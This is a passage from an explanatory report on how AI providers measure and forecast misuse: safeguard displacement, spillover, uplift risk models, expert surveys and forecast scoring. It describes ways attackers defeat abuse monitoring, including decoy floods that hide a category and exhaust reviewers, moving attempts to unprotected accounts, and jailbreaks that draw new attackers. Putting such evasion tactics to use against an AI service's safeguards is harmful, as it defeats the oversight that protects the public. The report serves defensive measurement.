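Attempts using technique 1 fell by 25 per 10,000 accounts where the safeguard was active, but they also fell by 2 where it wasn't, so the safeguard's net effect was a fall of 23. Attempts using technique 2 rose by 18 where the safeguard was active and by 1 where it wasn't, a net rise of 17. About 74% (17/23) of the attempts that the safeguard removed from technique 1 therefore reappeared as technique 2, and the safeguard reduced total attempts by only 6 per 10,000 accounts.

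The unprotected group is essential to this calculation. If a popular post had raised technique 2 from 10 to 20 among unprotected accounts, the net rise would have been 8, and displacement would have been about 35%. An analyst who looked only at the protected accounts would have reported 72% with or without the post.

These calculations need large groups. If each group had only 10,000 accounts, the 95% range for the net fall in technique 1 would run from about 0 to 46. With a million accounts in each group, the range for displacement would be about 64% to 84%. Both ranges would be too narrow if a few campaigns made most of the attempts.

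The provider also has to measure both groups in the same way. If the safeguard includes a new classifier, it should run on all accounts but block requests only in the protected group. Otherwise, the provider would detect more attempts in one group than in the other. Even then, the comparison doesn't show what happened to the remaining 6 attempts per 10,000 accounts. The attackers may have given up, moved to a rival or found a method that the classifier misses.

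Activating the safeguard for several groups on different dates gives stronger evidence. If use of technique 2 rises in each group soon after that group's activation date, an outside event is an unlikely explanation. The delay also shows how quickly attackers adapt.

Social networks run such experiments on a large scale. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) studied a system that chooses how to respond to suspected abuse, and compared 803,753 test accounts with 803,813 control accounts over two weeks in 2023. Some abusive traffic resumed almost immediately after the system presented a warning challenge, which suggested that some adversaries had learned to get around it. A weighted count of scraping requests, which copy the site's data automatically, still fell by 24% between 6 April and 8 May. That figure compares two dates rather than the test and control groups, so other changes during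 the month may have contributed to the fall.

If a provider withholds a safeguard from some accounts, people can use those accounts to do harm. The provider might accept this risk for a few weeks with spam but not with weapons. For the most dangerous categories, it may have to protect all accounts at once and rely on before-and-after comparisons, which are weaker evidence.

### Actors with accounts in both groups

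The comparison also assumes that the safeguard affects only the accounts that have it. If an actor has accounts in both groups, the safeguard can also change what happens on the unprotected accounts, an effect known as spillover. After a refusal on a protected account, the actor might retry technique 1 from an unprotected one, or might conclude that technique 1 no longer works and use technique 2 on every account.

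The next table continues the example with two equal groups. In the second row, actors move 10 attempts per 10,000 accounts to unprotected accounts. In the third row, they switch 10 attempts per 10,000 accounts from technique 1 to technique 2 on their unprotected accounts.

| What actors do | Net change in technique 1 | Net change in technique 2 | Apparent displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat each account separately | −23 | +17 | 74% |
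| Move technique 1 to unprotected accounts | −33 | +17 | 52% |
| Use technique 2 on unprotected accounts too | −13 | +7 | 54% |

If attackers move their technique 1 attempts to unprotected accounts, the safeguard looks more effective than it is. It seems to prevent 16 attempts per 10,000 accounts, but 10 of those have only moved to the unprotected group. Once the provider protects every account, these attackers can no longer move and may turn to technique 2. If attackers instead switch methods in both groups, comparing the groups misses part of their response, because the unprotected group changes too.

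Lin and Misra (2020), in *The Identity Fragmentation Bias*, analysed a similar problem in marketing, where a customer who uses several devices may appear under several identifiers. They found that the resulting bias can go in either direction and has no fixed limit under standard assumptions. Even a randomised experiment can make a helpful measure look harmful, or the reverse.

The usual remedy is to randomise actors instead of accounts. The provider links the accounts that seem to belong to one actor and puts them all in the same group. This works only for the links the provider can find, and attackers try to hide them. Investigators can check a sample of actors to see how many still have accounts in both groups.

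Making the unprotected group smaller can cause the experiment to exaggerate the safeguard's effect more. If only 5% of accounts lack the safeguard and attackers move 10 attempts per 10,000 protected accounts to them, the rate among unprotected accounts rises by 190 per 10,000. With two equal groups, it would rise by only 10 per 10,000.

### Decoys

Attackers may also try to distort the estimate. Suppose a provider normally sees 100 attempts of type A and 100 of type B each week. Someone who wants to hide type B adds 900 type A attempts as decoys. Type B's share falls from 50% to about 9% (100 of 1,100), although its rate is still 100 a week.

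The extra data also make the wrong conclusion look more certain, because the margin of error for type B's share shrinks from about 7 percentage points to less than 2. Reviewers who can read 200 randomly chosen cases a week used to see every type B attempt but now see only about 18.

Security specialists have long known about this tactic. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes attackers who flood a monitoring system with false alerts to conceal real attacks. *RADAMS* (2021) examines feints that do little damage themselves but use up the attention responders need for real attacks.

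Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, showed that an attacker can steer a posterior towards a chosen result just by repeating or removing real observations, if the analyst doesn't allow for such interference. A careful attacker can corrupt one conclusion and leave others almost unchanged, which makes the interference harder to notice. The paper's attacker knows the analyst's model and data. A misuser of an AI service usually knows neither and can't delete entries from the log, but repeating an attempt has much the same effect as copying an observation, and evading the detector is much like deleting one.

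The easiest protection is to track rates as well as shares, since the decoys don't change type B's rate. The provider can also reserve some reviewers for each category, so that a flood of cases in one doesn't take review time away from the others.

Grouping accounts by actor helps if few people produce the decoys. Suppose 20 actors make the type A attempts, another 20 make the type B attempts, and one more sends all 900 decoys. Type B's share of actors falls only from 50% to 49%. An attacker could defeat this measure by spreading the decoys over hundreds of accounts that investigators can't link, but that would be more expensive.

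Weighting attempts by severity limits how much decoys from a minor category distort the estimate. If a type B attempt causes 50 times as much harm as a type A attempt, type B accounts for 98% of expected harm without the decoys and still 83% with them, even if the analyst counts every decoy as a real type A attempt. None of these measures stops an attacker from adding type B decoys to wear out the reviewers who specialise in that type.

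### When the estimate directs the search

An estimate can become distorted without deliberate interference. A provider that thinks fraud is common will build better fraud detectors and assign more people to look for fraud. The provider will then find more of it, which raises the next estimate and seems to justify still more effort.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves, in a simple model, how far past records can skew where police look for crime. Each day, an officer visits one of two areas, chosen with a probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. Any crime the officer finds is added to the record, which makes another visit to that area more likely. When crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run split of visits depends on chance and the initial records. When an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one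 area and 11% of visits to the other, nearly all visits eventually go to the second area.

In a simulation with figures from Oakland, California, the model sent almost all police visits to one of two areas, which should have received 56.7% of them. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. User reports and tips from other companies could similarly help an AI provider, but they wouldn't fully correct a record of misuse that came mostly from the provider's own searches.

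The solution is inverse weighting, which makes each attempt found count for less where reviewers searched more. Suppose a provider has two equally large sets of conversations. A tenth of the first set are fraud attempts, and a tenth of the second are hacking attempts. Reviewers read 900 conversations from the first set and 100 from the second, and find 90 and 10 attempts. In the raw counts, fraud appears nine times as common as hacking. Dividing by the number of conversations read gives 10% for both. With a correction of this kind, the simulated police visits settled close to the true proportions.

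The correction requires some searching in every category, because a provider that never looks for hacking has no detections to correct. It also assumes that reviewers are equally good at recognising both kinds of misuse. Ensign and colleagues' model treats crime rates as fixed, so it doesn't account for people changing their behaviour when they are watched. If attackers leave a closely watched category, its count falls, the provider moves its reviewers elsewhere, and the attackers can return. The provider may then keep moving reviewers between categories instead of settling on one.

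A metric can be used for measurement or detection, but not both, according to Freeman's talk on his work at Facebook, *The Abuse Uncertainty Principle, and Other Lessons Learned from Measuring Abuse on the Internet* (2020). For example, if a provider blocks every account that uses a certain phrase, attackers will stop using the phrase. The number of accounts using it will then fall even if misuse doesn't.

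Pinterest never acts against content or users based on the labels from its daily measurement sample. An AI provider could hardly ignore a serious weapons attempt that reviewers found in such a sample, but it could act on these cases and still keep the sample out of the detector's training data. If the sample covers only one conversation in 10,000, attackers would learn little from these few interventions about what the reviewers look for.

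## Using the estimate in a risk calculation

To estimate risk, the provider multiplies the attack rate by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a successful attempt causes. The result can be far too low if more people attack once attacks start to work.

### The uplift model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out this calculation for a hypothetical provider that has to keep the expected harm from its model below a threshold. They estimate the model's uplift, which is the harm it adds to what people would do without it. The risk for one year is

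risk = a × D × (average of p(t) over the time attackers invest)

- a is the expected number of attempts in the year
- D is the expected damage from each success
- t is the time an attacker puts into an attempt
- p(t) is the chance of success after that much time

To take the average, the provider weights each p(t) by the share of attackers who invest that much time. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model. Both calculations use the same a, D and times, so only p(t) differs. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no model contains the success curve for an unprotected model, which contradicts its own definitions. The figures below follow the definitions.)

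Here, an attempt means a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. This meaning of "attempt" is much narrower than the one in a provider's log. The table shows an invented example.

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no model | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguarded model |
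|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 20% | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Weighted average | | 0.55% | 4.4% | 1% |

With 20 attempts a year, the provider should expect 0.2 successes with the safeguarded model and 0.11 with no model. If each success causes €100 million of damage, the uplift in expected damage is €9 million a year for the safeguarded model, compared with €77 million for the unprotected model.

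The last column comes from red-team tests, in which testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and the provider records how long it takes them to evade the safeguards. If evasion adds two months to a month's worth of requests, an attacker has the same chance of success after three months with the safeguards as after one month without them. This is why 1% appears in both columns.

The provider can't use the count from its log as the value of *a*. Most logged attempts last less than two weeks, some come from skilled people, and the log leaves out novices who never use the model. For example, reviewers might find 1,000 weapons attempts in a year and judge that only 15 were long efforts by novices. If experts estimated that novices made five more such efforts without the model, *a* would be 20.

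### When a jailbreak attracts attackers

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They accept that some are false but think a provider can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time, and another is that the attempts are independent. The model also assumes that novices need at least two weeks to succeed, which becomes harder to defend as AI speeds up the work.

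They also simulate the release of a universal jailbreak, which makes the model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a provider that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month has enough time. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change the rate or spacing of attempts.

This assumption can matter more than the jailbreak's effect on success rates. Suppose a jailbreak raises the average success rate in the invented example from 1% to 3%.

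| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jailbreak | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| After it, with no new attackers | 20 | 3% | 0.6 |
| After it, with new attackers | 60 | 3% | 1.8 |

If the number of attempts stays at 20, the expected number of successes triples to 0.6. If publicity about the jailbreak raises the number of attempts to 60, the expected number of successes rises ninefold to 1.8. The new attackers may be less persistent than the original ones. If the 40 extra attempts succeed only 1% of the time, the expected total is 1.0, which is still well above 0.6.

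Assuming that attempts succeed independently doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it can understate the chance of a very bad year. If 60 attempts each succeed 3% of the time independently, the expected number of successes is 1.8 and the chance of five or more is about 3%. Now suppose all 60 rely on one published method, which has a 50% chance of working at all. If it works, each attempt has a 6% chance of success. Overall, the expected number is still 1.8, but the chance of five or more is about 15%.

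Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a formula that lets the number of attempts differ between a world with AI and a world without it. For each kind of attack, they multiply attempts, success rate and harm per success in each world, then subtract the product without AI from the product with it. In the example, the jailbreak gets 60 attempts, compared with 20 without the model, so the uplift is 60 × 3% − 20 × 0.55%, or 1.69 successes. Using 60 attempts for both worlds would give only 1.47, because that assumes the 40 newcomers would have tried even without the model.

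A more flexible formula still needs numbers. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for cyberattacks as illustrations, to be replaced by structured expert estimates, incident data and audited tests of safeguards. For biological misuse, they found the evidence too thin to support a figure. The damage term is also uncertain. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

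### Asking experts how many people will attack

Providers that lack data on a kind of attack can ask experts. In December 2025, researchers led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a powerful state. Each model multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

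Separating the number of actors from the number of attempts per actor shows how much of the total depends on a few people, as it does in a log. AI can also affect the two numbers differently, by bringing in new attackers or by letting existing ones make more attempts.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, would change if attackers had increasingly capable AI systems. The researchers described a system's capability by the hardest task it could complete in two hacking tests. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

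The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors and the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that part of the difference may be mathematical, since a probability can't exceed one but a number of attackers has no upper limit. The disagreement about quantities can still have a large effect on the risk estimate. If experts' estimates run from 50 to 500 actors and from 10% to 15% for the chance of success, using the highest number of actors instead of the lowest multiplies the total risk by 10, while using the highest chance of success instead of the lowest multiplies it by only 1.5.

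For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Automating the survey therefore works worst for quantities, which are the hardest numbers to estimate.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Data on unsuccessful attacks and on the number of attackers are scarce, and the models don't include defenders' responses to AI-assisted attacks. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so a provider would have to account for its own safeguards.

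Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, found a similar pattern when they surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and forecasters in each round about worms that destroy data. Respondents broadly agreed on the size of the overall risk but disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Agreement on the total risk can therefore hide disagreement about who will attack, which a provider needs to know when choosing a safeguard.

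Expert forecasts can also go out of date quickly. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful kind of exploit by 2031, and the median forecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because AI's ability to develop exploits improved sharply in 2026.

### Combining experts and logs

A provider's log is better evidence than expert judgment of how many people currently attempt a common kind of misuse on its service. But experts can also consider people who use other tools, models that don't exist yet, and what would happen without AI. The provider can use the experts' estimate as the prior for the rate in a Gamma-Poisson model and update it with the log.

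Suppose experts expect 30 attempts a year in some category, with a standard deviation of 20. The provider then records 10 attempts in six months, using a detector that misses very few. The updated estimate is about 21 a year with a standard deviation of 6, so half a year of data has removed most of the uncertainty about the present rate.

The narrower estimate applies to the defences in place during those six months. If a jailbreak appears or the provider releases a much more capable model, the experts' wider range may again be the better guide. The provider should therefore keep the experts' original estimates and reasons as well as the updated figure.

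### Recording forecasts before the data arrive

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) argues that numerical forecasts are useful partly because people can check them. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no rise, analysts know to review the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

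The check is fair only if analysts set the forecast and the scoring method in advance. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* deposited its evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. A provider could similarly record the probability of each possible count, the defences it expects to have in place and the method it will use to measure the result. If the measurement method isn't recorded, a change to the detector could make a bad forecast look good.

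Forecasts often depend on a decision or event that hasn't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for forecasts of harms, including cybercrime losses. Many questions were tied to scenarios of AI progress, and only forecasts for the scenario that occurs can be scored. A provider faces the same problem when it forecasts attacks with and without a new safeguard, but it can check both forecasts if it introduces the safeguard for some accounts first.

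An analyst can backtest a new forecasting method by choosing a past date, hiding all data that arrived after it, forecasting the next month, and repeating this for other dates throughout the log. The hidden data must include later corrections, such as links between accounts that investigators took months to discover. A backtest is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded in advance, because an analyst who knows what happened may choose a method that fits it.

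### Scores, baselines and coverage

A forecast should beat a simple rule, such as predicting that next month will be the same as last month. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases. At the state level, only seven of 22 teams' models did better than a baseline centred on the latest week's count. Cyber data are also hard to forecast. *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (Bonhomme, 2026) found a standard time-series model unreliable for forecasting reports of activity around software flaws, and suggests simple decay curves for short-term forecasts.

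To compare probability forecasts, the analyst can use the Brier score (the squared error from the forecasting experiment described earlier) or the log score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened). Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), the log score penalizes overconfidence severely, while the Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence about equally.

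The choice can change which forecaster scores best. Suppose that in one month out of 12, a new method makes up more than a tenth of attempts. The table shows the average scores of three forecasters who each gave this event the same probability every month.

| Forecast each month | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.082 | 0.39 |
| 8.3% (the actual frequency) | 0.076 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.090 | 0.34 |

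Both scores rank the actual frequency first, but the Brier score ranks 1% above 20% and the log score does the reverse. A provider worried about missing a new method therefore has reason to use the log score. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) points out one practical drawback of the log score for forecasts of counts. If a count occurs that the simulation never produced, the forecast gave it a probability of zero and the log score is infinite. The analyst can avoid this by giving every possible count at least a small probability.

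Interval coverage is easier to explain to managers. About 95% of observed counts should fall within the 95% intervals, or about 49 of 52 in a year of weekly forecasts. If weekly counts average 25 and their variance is 15 times their mean, as it was for the security events described earlier, a Poisson model's 95% intervals would contain only about 40% of the counts, and the analyst would notice within a couple of months. Coverage can't be the only test, because an interval from zero to a million would always contain the count. Among forecasts with correct coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most useful.

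### The week after a safeguard changes

A forecasting model's good average score may come almost entirely from weeks in which nothing changed. In the hypothetical year below, a provider adds one major safeguard, and two models forecast the number of misuse attempts using each method.

| | Average error in 51 ordinary weeks | Error in the week after the safeguard | Average error over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
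| Model that repeats recent behaviour | 2 | 50 | 2.9 |
| Model of attackers' choices | 4 | 10 | 4.1 |

The first model has the better average, but its error is five times as large in the week after the safeguard is introduced. Its good score in ordinary weeks shows that it can predict attackers' behaviour while defences stay the same. That score is not evidence of whether attackers will switch methods, give up or arrive in greater numbers when defences change.

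Epidemic forecasters have had this problem with real data. Lopez and colleagues found that fewer than half of the observed counts fell within the forecasts' 95% intervals during the growth phases of three COVID-19 waves. After repeated failures of this kind, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In Germany and Poland, most models struggled to beat a simple baseline for cases in autumn 2020 but beat it for most forecasts in early 2021. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* attributes the earlier difficulty to rapidly changing public-health measures. The comparison is limited because a virus can't respond to announced defences as an attacker can, but it shows that forecasts can fail when defences change, even without a strategic opponent.

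A provider should score its forecasts for the weeks after a safeguard change separately. The baseline for those weeks should assume that attackers keep their old methods and only the success rates change. A model of attackers' choices is useful only if it predicts misuse better than this baseline. Adding three safeguards a year would give only three such tests. Rolling out each safeguard in stages gives one test per stage, although the tests are not fully independent because attackers may learn from earlier stages.

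### Choosing between a point estimate and a worst case

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the size of a risk depends partly on how the analyst states the question. For example, if each conversation has a one in 100 million chance of causing serious harm and there are 120 million conversations a year, the chance that at least one causes serious harm during the year is about 70%. An analyst can also report a low, middle or high value from the range of uncertainty, so two honest reports on the same data can disagree.

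A point estimate is good enough when errors do little harm and the provider can correct them soon, such as when planning computing capacity for classifiers or choosing between two safeguards against common spam. For staffing, the provider may want a somewhat higher figure. In the earlier example with an average of 23.3 attempts a week, suppose that having capacity to review one attempt too few is four times as bad as having capacity for one too many. The best plan is then to staff for about 28 attempts a week, a number that actual attempts will exceed in only one week in five.

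For rare attacks with severe consequences, the provider needs a worst case as well as a point estimate. Suppose the provider in the jailbreak example can accept 0.5 expected successes a year. The expected number is 0.2 in normal conditions and 1.8 with a jailbreak that draws 60 attempts. If the provider thinks there is a 10% chance that the jailbreak conditions will hold all year, its point estimate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36, which is acceptable. The estimate reaches 0.5 when that chance is about 19%. The provider can't tell from a log of a period without a jailbreak whether the true chance is 10% or 25%, so it shouldn't approve the model on the point estimate alone.

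The worst case also needs limits, because an analyst can always imagine more attackers. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative may "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. A provider could base its upper limit for the success rate on the unprotected model. It could base its upper limit for attempts on the largest surge it has seen after similar news, plus a margin for larger surges. In the example, 60 attempts at the unprotected model's 4.4% success rate give 2.6 expected successes a year.

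Even this worst case can be tolerable if the provider closes the hole within a month. The extra risk then lasts for a twelfth of the year, and the expected total is about 0.2 + (2.6 − 0.2) / 12 = 0.4 successes, which is below the limit of 0.5. But this calculation assumes that attackers stop making progress when the provider acts. Someone who has already obtained the necessary help can carry on without the model, so for the most dangerous requests the provider has to plan for the full worst case before release.
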